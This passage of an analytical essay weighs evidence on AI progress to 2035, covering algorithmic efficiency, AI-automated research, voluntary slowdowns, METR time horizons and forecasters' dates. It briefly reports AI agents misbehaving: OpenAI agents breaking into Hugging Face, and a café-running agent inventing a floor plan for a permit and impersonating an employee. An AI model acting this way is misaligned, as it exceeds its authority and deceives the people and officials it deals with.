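This complicates the measurement. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a run of a certain size, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in run size. Suppose also that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and nobody invents anything else. Efficiency then improves by 53 percent a year relative to the old method, but not at all relative to last year's model, which already used the new one. The 53 percent annual gain would also stop if compute stopped growing.

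Gundlach and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern. A series of increasingly large modern models becomes 63 percent more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when measured against ordinary Transformers.

Davidson accepts the point but thinks it makes little difference to the figures AI companies use internally, because they probably measure progress every few months, and training compute grows little in that time. In a made-up example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3×10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold saving. To remove the effect of scale, it could use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5×10²⁵ operations to match that model, the saving at constant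 compute is 2.5-fold, which is most of the reported 3.3-fold.

Davidson's numbers are invented, and only the companies can supply real ones. Until they do, the rate of algorithmic progress at constant compute is uncertain by at least a factor of two. Patel and Han's figure of 1.6-fold a year is a useful low estimate because they compared methods at the same small scale, where improvements designed for large runs hardly help.

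This weakens the LessWrong essay's reply to Ord, which assumed that methods become three times as efficient each year. If they become only 1.6 times as efficient, the avoidable error would fall by 11 percent a year under flat spending, instead of 20 percent. Better methods also depend partly on compute, so a shortage of chips would slow both.

### Does compute still predict performance?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024), the AI100 panel member, questions whether bigger models are always better and whether compute is a good guide to performance. She raises the issue because some governments apply stricter rules to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. If compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, such rules will miss capable small models and cover weak large ones.

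According to Dubach, Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* plots two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with published weights, and finds a systematic trend of small models beating much larger ones. Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not how well a model will do the tasks people care about.

But rapid algorithmic progress would produce the same trend even if scale mattered as much as ever. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a model needs only a twenty-seventh of the compute to match one built three years earlier. Compute then predicts performance poorly across models from different years, even though using more compute in any given year still produces a better model. To show that scale itself matters less, Hooker would have to compare large and small models built at the same time with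 the same methods.

Some of the success of small models may also depend on large ones. DistilBERT, a 2019 model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the compute. As Epoch AI points out, researchers usually count only the small model's compute. Imitation can reproduce an existing level of ability with little compute, but only after someone has trained the large model.

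Hooker's evidence suggests that large training runs could become harder to finance. If a small model can match last year's best within months, the company that paid for the large one has little time to earn its money back. But a cheaper model of the same quality is still progress for users, and a developer can run it for longer on each problem or use many copies of it for research.

### AI as a research worker

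AI systems are starting to help with AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether this could become a runaway feedback loop, in which better AI does more of the research that produces still better AI, without more chips. Even a much weaker loop could make up for slower growth in chips, money and text.

AI already does much of the research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) put the figure at 5.7 per researcher by October. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while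 a person supervised. The figure is based partly on Claude's own ratings.

Running time is a poor measure of results, so success rates are more useful. The success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours between March and October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Some of the rise in success rates may have come from researchers giving the agents different tasks.

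OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40 percent of the team's headcount or 30 percent of its compute. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without, so agents make each person about two thirds more productive. The answers suggest that compute is scarcer than people, since losing 30 percent of it seems as bad as losing 40 percent of the staff. Agents also increase the demand for chips, even as they ease the shortage of labour.

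Whether such a loop can sustain itself depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does the research, higher efficiency also means more AI researchers on the same chips. When r is above 1, each doubling of total effort more than doubles the number of AI researchers, so the next doubling takes less time and progress accelerates. Progress slows down when r is below 1, because each doubling then takes longer than the last.

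A common estimate of r divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Researchers disagree about how to measure algorithmic progress, and the choice can determine whether the loop sustains itself. Suppose inputs have grown 2.5-fold a year, or 1.3 doublings. If efficiency grew threefold, or 1.6 doublings, r is 1.2 and the loop sustains itself. If efficiency grew only 2.1-fold, as Gundlach and colleagues calculate, r is 0.8 and the loop dies out.

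Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds a second condition. More copies of a weak model cannot replace a strong researcher, so AI must also become able to do a growing share of the tasks that research consists of. People have to do the rest. Even with unlimited compute for the automated tasks, total research output cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

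where L is the output of the human researchers alone, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, research output can then be at most about 6 times what people achieve alone. If it can do 90 percent, the ceiling is about 370 times.

Tadepalli estimates one return for each condition, and the loop sustains itself only if both exceed 1. The return for capability, estimated from METR's time horizons, is 3.45. The return for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that varied all the inputs within their margins of error, the loop sustained itself 49 percent of the time. It never did so in the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency, but it did in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

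The 49 percent covers only whether AI can replace human thinking in research. Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models, and a shortage of it could stop the loop even if both conditions hold. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) argues that methods like the Transformer show their advantage only at large scale, so automated researchers limited to small experiments might test such a method and discard it. This may be less of a problem for improvements to data. Patel and Han report a remark by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements to training text are of a kind that automated researchers could simply test.

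Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that real research is harder than the benchmarks, that ideas get harder to find, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. If Naam and Tadepalli define the loop's strength the same way, Naam's estimate corresponds to a return of 0.1 to 0.2, well below Tadepalli's interval, but the two models may differ too much to compare directly. Naam also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

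AI could keep the trend since 2019 going even without a runaway loop. Suppose r is 0.7, too low for the loop to sustain itself. If total research effort grew only 1.5-fold a year, efficiency would grow 1.3-fold a year. If automated researchers made effort grow fourfold a year, efficiency would grow 2.6-fold, close to the estimates for 2012 to 2023. This could last only as long as companies kept adding chips to run the automated researchers. AI research labour can therefore make up for a shortage of people or fresh text much better than for a shortage of compute.

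### Slowing down by choice

Developers have also begun to slow down on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer after its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

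A restriction on one model can have little effect on overall research. In August OpenAI found early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and limited where staff could run it. Within a week the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent, but staff offset about 85 percent of the drop by moving computing power to other models.

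Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss would go further. Companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the proposal but expects two side effects that would distort the trend. Post-training could continue, so capability might keep rising while the loss stayed the same. Companies would also keep finding better methods without using them in pretraining. If efficiency tripled each year, a company that left the agreement after two years could train a model as if it had nine times the compute, and return almost immediately to a point close to the old trend.

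A limit would also give companies a reason to make the loss look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to some tokens that do occur, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. Under such an agreement, a flat loss curve in 2027 or 2028 could mean that companies lacked chips or text, were complying with the limit, or were gaming the measure.

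## From the trend since 2012 to a human-like agent around 2035

A shortage of text or chips would slow the methods that depend on them. People who hold the steady-advance view expect developers to find other methods, as they have since 2012. The argument that steady progress leads to a human-like agent around 2035 has four steps, which come from different people.

1. Deep learning has advanced rapidly and continuously since AlexNet in 2012. *When will we spend enough to train transformative AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this claim and adds that since 2018 the gains have come more from compute than from better algorithms.
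2. Several methods produced this advance, and scaling up language models is only one of them. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later worked at Tesla, said so in October 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*. He has lived through two or three "seismic shifts" in the field, and expects more because they come with surprising regularity.
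3. When one method stops paying off, another takes over at about the same pace. Both 80,000 Hours and Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog essay, argue this.
4. At that pace, developers will need about ten more years to supply the abilities that agents still lack. This is Karpathy's estimate, and ten years from October 2025 is October 2035.

Only the last step produces a date, and that step is based on intuition. When Patel asked why a decade and not one year or 50, Karpathy cited about 15 years of watching other people's predictions turn out right or wrong. He considers the remaining problems solvable but difficult, and said that "it just feels like a decade to me". His standard is an agent that an employer could hire like an employee or an intern. Coding agents that run tools in a loop already worked well at the time, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *AGI is still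 a decade away*, so the forecast concerns something much broader.

Two months later Karpathy tried newer coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". His reaction shows how quickly one of the weaknesses behind his ten-year estimate could shrink. It doesn't contradict the estimate, because he was writing only about code.

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, divides the same period differently. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and that research now matters most again. This supports the claim that several methods drove progress, but it is weaker support for a steady pace. Sutskever also said companies liked scaling because it was low-risk, since they knew that more compute and data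 would give a better model. Research discoveries can't be scheduled in the same way. His forecast for AI that learns like a person is correspondingly wide, at "five to twenty" years (2030 to 2045), according to *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a critical essay.

### Will another method arrive in time?

According to 80,000 Hours, new drivers of progress have kept appearing because researchers can tell when returns are falling and start looking for alternatives, and because more researchers join the field each year. More fundamental advances, such as the Transformer, have arrived roughly once a decade.

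*Do confident short timelines make sense?* is an online debate between Abram and Tsvi, who disagree about how far to trust this pattern. Abram, who expects fast progress, points to two changes of method: chat training in November 2022 and reinforcement learning on checkable problems in September 2024. Tsvi asks what justifies extrapolating from such cases. Tsvi thinks a strong mind depends on many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search, and that people have found few of them so far. Abram replies that researchers can keep trying, since they lose only time and money when an attempt fails.

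Many researchers spent years training networks to play games, which Karpathy calls a misstep. His own project at OpenAI tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but the agents started by pressing keys at random and almost never succeeded, so they had almost nothing to learn from. Training of that kind worked only years later, once developers could start from a language model. Progress since 2012 looks steadier in hindsight than it was for people working on the wrong method, and the next ten years could include another misstep.

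Astral Codex Ten estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will last about another T. Applied to the gap since the last big advance, the chance that the next one comes within t years is

P = t / (T + t)

The Transformer appeared in 2017, so T is nine in 2026. The chance of an equally important advance is 25 percent within three years and 50 percent within nine, by 2035. For an advance as large as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, T is 16 and the chance by 2035 is 36 percent.

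This comes closest to a calculation that gives 2035, but each estimate uses a single interval, and the rule ignores everything else known about the field. Astral Codex Ten treats the results as upper limits on the expected wait, because the number of researchers has grown so fast. It also argues that a new method could spread quickly, because large data centres now exist. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, but developers spent most of that time building up to the necessary scale.

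Sutskever adds that researchers can develop new ideas without more compute, since no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 graphics chips. Patel objects that the Transformer became the standard only after people tested it at larger and larger scales. If the next method's advantage also appears mainly in large runs, a slowdown in compute would delay its adoption even if someone had already invented it.

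### The dates implied by the time horizon

The trend in METR's time horizon gives much earlier dates than 2035. The 50 percent horizon was about 40 hours in November 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings. Reaching a horizon of that length would take 20 months at the current doubling time of 3.6 months, or 39 months at the older doubling time of seven months. If it took until December 2035, the doubling time would have to average 19 months.

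So either progress slows to a fraction of the slowest rate METR has measured since 2019, or a human-like agent requires more than a 50 percent chance of finishing a well-defined project that takes a person one working year. The table shows how much a stricter standard changes the date. The 80 and 99 percent horizons are extrapolations from METR's curve, and the last row uses Naam's estimate for work inside OpenAI.

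| Standard | Horizon now | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Date at 3.6 months | Date at 7 months | Doubling time that gives December 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on METR's tasks | 40 h | 5.6 | mid-2028 | early 2030 | 19 months |
| 80% on METR's tasks | 8 h | 8.0 | spring 2029 | mid-2031 | 14 months |
| 99% on METR's tasks | 12 min | 13.3 | late 2030 | mid-2034 | 8 months |
| 80% on work inside OpenAI | 12 min | 13.3 | late 2030 | mid-2034 | 8 months |

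On either of the last two standards, a human-like agent would arrive in the mid-2030s if the doubling time returned to seven months. A slowdown after 2028 would lead to a similar date. 80,000 Hours thinks that if growth in compute and in the number of researchers both slow sharply, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven. If the horizon kept its current pace until the end of 2028 and then slowed by that much, it would reach 2,000 hours on those two standards between autumn 2033 and summer 2035. This slowdown is the most plausible route to 2035, and it doesn't require any method to fail.

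But these standards may be too strict. Few employers can expect 99 percent of year-long projects to succeed, and the professionals METR hired completed only about half of their longer tasks. A manager who checks an employee's work every week doesn't need the employee to work for a year without a serious mistake. An agent that could reliably do a month's work between checks would be useful in many jobs, and it would arrive sooner on every row of the table.

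Karpathy's own account of reliability also implies an earlier date than his forecast. *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, a forum thread about the interview, quotes his phrase "march of nines", by which he means that going from 90 to 99 percent reliability takes as much work as going from 99 to 99.9. During his five years at Tesla, the self-driving team gained two or three nines. If mistakes compound, each extra nine lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long, so Tesla's pace corresponds to a horizon that doubles every six to nine months. At that pace, which is close to METR's long-run rate, the 50 percent horizon would grow from 40 to 2,000 hours between 2029 and 2031. Karpathy's decade must therefore come from a much higher standard of reliability or from abilities that agents lack altogether. He names several such abilities, including handling images and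 sound well enough, using a computer and, above all, learning on the job.

### Learning on the job

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Whatever it reads during a task goes into its context, the text it can refer to while it works. An agent can therefore use a page of instructions very well during the task, but it loses the page afterwards unless the system saves notes. Karpathy compares the parameters to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the context to working memory. In the same interview, Patel estimated that one version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each token of training text, compared with 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, or 35 million times as much.

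In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel makes this his main argument against very early dates. Developers pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. A system that learned as people do wouldn't need them, so Patel concludes from the spending that developers don't expect to have one soon. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a network could easily learn to do that. Patel answers that the training would work only on slides prepared the way her laboratory prepares them. He adds that most jobs involve a hundred such small judgements a day, which differ between workplaces and even from one day to the next.

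He expects learning on the job to improve gradually and to reach human level in another five to ten years, between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. He expects AGI, which he defines as the ability to automate 95 percent of knowledge work, within a decade or two, so 2035 is near the early end of his AGI forecast.

The spending on practice environments is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. Even a system that could learn on the job would be cheaper to run if developers taught it common skills once, instead of having every copy learn them separately. Patel accepts this for tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on company-specific knowledge.

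A reply posted below the essay offers three ways around the problem. Agents might learn well enough within their context by keeping notes and rereading them. A large group of agents could also identify the skills it lacks, build environments for practicing those skills and retrain itself. Finally, AI that automates coding and helps with experiments could speed up research enough to finish the remaining work in one to three years instead of five to 15. Patel had already called this last idea implausible because automated researchers that lack a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem people have failed to solve for decades.

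Events in 2026 weakened that objection without settling it. AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, according to 80,000 Hours, so a system can do original research without learning on the job. But a proof is much easier to check than a new way of learning, which researchers have to test by training models and watching how they perform over weeks or months. In October 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed current systems' inability to keep updating their parameters among their biggest weaknesses.

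An agent with this weakness never becomes familiar with a project, so it stays in the position of a new contractor. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to complete tasks on its own software. If that ratio stayed the same for longer work, it would equal roughly two to four doublings of the time horizon, a delay of 8 to 15 months at the current rate or 16 to 29 months at the older one. That isn't enough to move the date from 2028 to 2035. The delay would be much longer only if the ratio grew with the length of the work. It may well grow, because someone a year into a job relies on far more accumulated knowledge than someone a week into it, but no one has measured the ratio over such periods.

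### Learning from few examples

Models also need far more practice than people to learn the same thing. The essay *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, published in November 2025, uses DeepMind's AlphaStar as its main example. AlphaStar reached the top league of the computer game StarCraft II after studying human games and then playing the equivalent of 60,000 years of games against itself. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have had 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar had more than 2,500 times as much. The essay put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well below one in a thousand.

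One of its arguments was that language models had never produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field, which suggested that they could not go beyond their training data. That argument no longer holds after the mathematical results of 2026, but those results do not show that models learn efficiently. The systems that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, wrote more than 100 billion tokens to do so, which 80,000 Hours equates to over a thousand years of human thought.

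Whether inefficient learning matters depends on how much experience is available. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job that a person learns in six months. That is 500 years of experience, which 10,000 copies working in parallel could collect in 18 days. The reply to Patel makes this argument for jobs that many copies can do at once, but concedes that AI could not learn to win a war this way, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand separate wars. Experience of private work is also hard to get, because few recordings exist of psychotherapy sessions or closed-door business negotiations, and clients might not let thousands of agents practise on them.

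Data efficiency may improve. Abram cites the BabyLM Challenge, a contest in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. Some entries matched GPT-2 after researchers changed the design and trained on the same text repeatedly. This shows that some of the inefficiency comes from how developers usually train models, but GPT-2 is far less capable than a system that can learn a new job.

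Sutskever thinks models learn inefficiently because they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and will probably have the better career. Evolution might explain why people learn to see or move so easily, but it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming, so Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning. As The Decoder (2025) reported, he later clarified that scaling would keep improving models but that "something important" would still be missing.

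### Reliability in open-ended work

Poor generalisation would matter most in work where no program can check the result. Sutskever described a model that introduced a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brought back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspects that developers choose training tasks with well-known tests in mind, so scores rise faster than general competence. If he is right, the horizon on METR's tasks overstates how close models are to doing most jobs.

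Agents became better at less tidy work during 2026. Claude 3.7 was very bad at the computer game Pokémon in early 2025, while Claude Fable 5 finished one of the games in 50 hours using only screen images, roughly as fast as a person. Ken Griffin, who runs a large hedge fund, said in January that AI's work looked insightful for a few sentences and was "garbage" after that. By May he said agents were doing work in hours or days that had taken staff with master's degrees and doctorates weeks or months.

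METR's November tests of judgement and Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's tasks are more direct evidence than an executive's impression, which is not a measurement, or a game, which is much more predictable than an office. Both sets of tests show that models are still weak at open-ended work, but neither shows how fast they are improving, which is what a forecast for 2035 depends on. 80,000 Hours considers slow progress on open-ended work the strongest argument against AGI by 2030, and thinks such obstacles could delay AGI to the late 2030s.

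The list of missing abilities may also keep growing. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that people see the full size of a problem like human-level AI only after solving parts of it, so the remaining work they can see shrinks little as they make progress. Patel admits that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He expects to find further gaps in 2030, even after good progress on learning. If the list does keep growing, a human-like agent could remain ten years away for a long time, and adding ten years to the date of an interview would be a poor way to forecast its arrival.

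### Is slow adoption a sign of missing abilities?

AI's economic effects have lagged behind its test scores. One explanation is that businesses are slow to adopt any new technology. 80,000 Hours also points to legal requirements and customers who prefer to deal with a person. Patel calls this explanation "cope". He argues that companies hire skilled immigrants all the time, and that a human-like agent would be easier to hire than a person because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes and an employer could copy one that had proved itself. If such agents existed, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on them.

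The comparison is convincing for a human-like agent, but it doesn't rule out slow adoption of less capable agents. A company that uses today's agents has to reorganise its work around their weaknesses, which takes time even when the result is worthwhile. Slow adoption would delay a human-like agent only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for new models and the experience that agents gain at work.

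Revenue can therefore serve as a rough measure of how useful AI has become. 80,000 Hours thinks that systems earning $10 trillion a year would be close to AGI, and puts current revenue from frontier models at about $100 billion. Revenue would reach $10 trillion in late 2030 if it tripled each year, as it did in 2024, or in mid-2029 if it grew 5.5-fold each year, as in 2026.

In Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil expects the industry's growth rate to fall by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles. Revenue would then reach $10 trillion around the beginning of 2036 if we start from the 2026 growth rate, or in 2041 if we start from the 2024 rate. Revenue growth can therefore produce a forecast near 2035 without any assumption about which abilities are missing. So far, however, growth has sped up, from threefold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold in 2026.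 Patel had expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions by 2030, but at these rates it will get there in 2027 or 2028.

### How dated forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

80,000 Hours gives rough odds of 40 percent that AI has transformative effects within the next few years, 30 percent that it gets there more slowly but before 2036, and 30 percent for everything else, including decades of only gradual change. The first two add up to 70 percent by the end of 2035, although 80,000 Hours says that each figure can move by 25 points depending on the day. On these odds, a human-like agent will probably exist by the end of 2035, and the most likely dates are earlier.

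The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has changed its dates several times. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI overtakes people in 2027. They considered that year the most likely, but their medians, the dates by which they put the chance at 50 percent, were somewhat later. The group then began to forecast when an automated coder would arrive, which it defines as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. By April it had moved to mid-2028, according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to a fuller copy of the same update.

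Part of that change came from new measurements, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

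The largest change came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, this milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, gave this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. The change followed METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, which covers one year at one company and depends heavily on the method of analysis. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

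LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, gives a much later date. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's median for AGI was 2050 in a survey from April and May 2026. The gap is partly due to LEAP's definition, which requires AGI to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person would cost. An automated researcher could meet the AI Futures Project's standard while failing at law, sales or management. The survey also closed before METR measured a horizon of a working week and before the mathematical results of the autumn.

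Even so, a difference of more than 20 years is too large for definitions and timing to explain. The AI Futures Project expects automated research to supply the missing abilities quickly, with AI surpassing experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years after an automated coder, according to 80,000 Hours. If that is right, there is little reason to expect a human-like agent to take until 2035. But someone who doubts it can accept an automated coder in 2028 and still expect learning on the job to take until the mid-2030s, as Patel does.

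## Which observations would tell the views apart

An observation can help decide between two views only if they give it different probabilities. The likelihood ratio measures the difference. It is the probability of the observation under one view divided by its probability under the other, and it tells a reader how far to shift the odds:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | view A) / P(observation | view B)

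A new record on Epoch AI's capabilities index would do little to tell the views apart, because even slow progress produces records. Thirteen models set one in the 21 months to June 2026. For example (all the probabilities here are invented), a reader might think exponential growth and flattening equally likely before a new model sets a record in early 2027. If the chance of that record was 99 percent under exponential growth and 90 percent under flattening, the ratio of the two is 1.1, and the reader's confidence in exponential growth rises only from 50 to 52 percent.

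At the current pace, METR's 50 percent time horizon would pass a working month by the middle of 2027. The probability that it does so before the end of that year is therefore 80 percent under the exponential view and 10 percent under the flattening view. If it does, the likelihood ratio is 8, and confidence in the exponential view rises to 89 percent. If it doesn't, the ratio is 20 to 90, and confidence falls to 18 percent.

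METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then run away. A doubling rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments already makes extra research labour useless, but the shortage could still take effect later.

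### What each view predicts for 2027 to 2030

Few advocates of the three views have made numerical predictions. The table extrapolates the rates behind each view and gives a proposed threshold where no rate exists.

| Observable | Flattening | Exponential | Steady advance to 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss against the scaling-law forecast | Above forecast, or on forecast while added compute removes only 4–13% of avoidable error a year | On or below forecast; added compute removes 19% or more a year | On forecast at about 13% a year, until another method takes over |
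| 50% time horizon, from 40 hours in November 2026 | Fewer than two more doublings by the end of 2030 | About ten or more, one every 3 to 5 months | Three to six, one every 8 to 19 months |
| Yearly efficiency gain at fixed compute | Below 1.5-fold | 3-fold or more | 1.5- to 3-fold |
| Yearly gain on Epoch AI's index at fixed loss | Below 3 points | 7 points or more | 3 to 7 points, with jumps when a new method arrives |
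| Untidy month-long projects that the best agent completes in full (3% in mid-2026) | Below 20% in 2030 | Above 50% by the end of 2028 | 20–50% in 2030 |
| Horizon after six months on a project, compared with a fresh copy of the same agent | Less than 1.5 times as long | 5 times as long by 2028, unless retraining makes this unnecessary | Twice as long by 2030 |
| Frontier AI revenue against yearly investment (about $600 billion in 2026) | Below half in 2030, or investment falls | Revenue exceeds investment by the end of 2029 | Revenue catches up around 2030 |

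The time horizon will first distinguish the exponential view from the other two. A doubling time of 12 months in 2027 would be strong evidence against the exponential view, but it would hardly help distinguish flattening from a steady advance, since the horizon would grow more slowly than now under both. The horizon can distinguish those two only if its doubling time keeps lengthening.

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thought AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability by the start of 2028. Reaching a month from an 80 percent horizon of about eight hours in November 2026 takes 4.4 doublings. That would happen by March 2028 at the current pace and by mid-2029 at the older pace of seven months per doubling.

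Efficiency at fixed compute may be the most useful figure companies could publish. In Tadepalli's simulations, it accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether AI research can become self-sustaining.

Proponents of each view also have to say in advance which scale they use to measure progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in abilities, exponential growth or anything in between.

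### Measuring untidy work

The row on untidy projects uses AA-Briefcase, a test that gives agents a month's worth of office work spread across thousands of disorganised files. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that even the best model, Claude Fable 5, fully completed a task only about 3 percent of the time.

Models do far better when someone has defined the task for them. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of specific tasks from 44 professions, the best models beat human experts about 40 percent of the time in September 2025. By mid-2026, AI graders preferred the human's answer to Fable 5's less than 5 percent of the time. The earlier graders were human, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

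Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in real businesses, put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The agent hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and impersonated an employee to seek an alcohol licence. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The loss is weak evidence, because most new cafés run by people fail too. If an agent made a profit in competition with human managers, Wiblin would treat that as a major sign that AI was close to doing whole jobs.

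None of these tests measures whether models' performance on untidy work is catching up with their performance on tidy work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimates that the time horizon on easily checked software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, though he had expected it to be four times as long. Naam, who compares benchmarks with work inside OpenAI, also finds the gap widening. Evaluators could test this by giving each new generation of models the same untidy projects, with human graders and a fixed budget.

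### Newman's indicators

Around the turn of 2025, the blogger Steve Newman described a slow and a fast path to AGI, which he defined as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95 percent of economic activity, in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. On the slow path, gains from pretraining fade, reasoning models improve mainly at well-defined problems, and 2035 passes without drastic change. On the fast path, agents become truly useful in 2026, though Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028.

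Newman expected the fast path to bring major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. The table sorts these indicators into eight groups.

| Sign of the fast path | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Another major step in reasoning, with superhuman scores on very hard tests | Met in mathematics |
| Similar gains on tasks without clear answers | Undecided; METR's tests of judgement gave weak results |
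| Wide use of agents for long tasks | Met in software; patchy elsewhere |
| Few silly mistakes and good resistance to tricks | Not met in open settings |
| AI that fits into a workplace as a new employee would | Not met, despite fast-growing revenue |
| A larger model that is better on many fronts, preferably by the end of 2025 | Met a few months late, by Anthropic's Mythos |
| Geometric growth in spending on data centres | Met |
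| One breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models | No clear case |

About half the signs have appeared, which by Newman's own rule is too few for AGI by 2028 or 2029. But parts of the slow scenario have also proved wrong. In that scenario, pundits are still announcing the "Year of the Agent" well past 2030, but programmers began handing substantial projects to AI in December 2025, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

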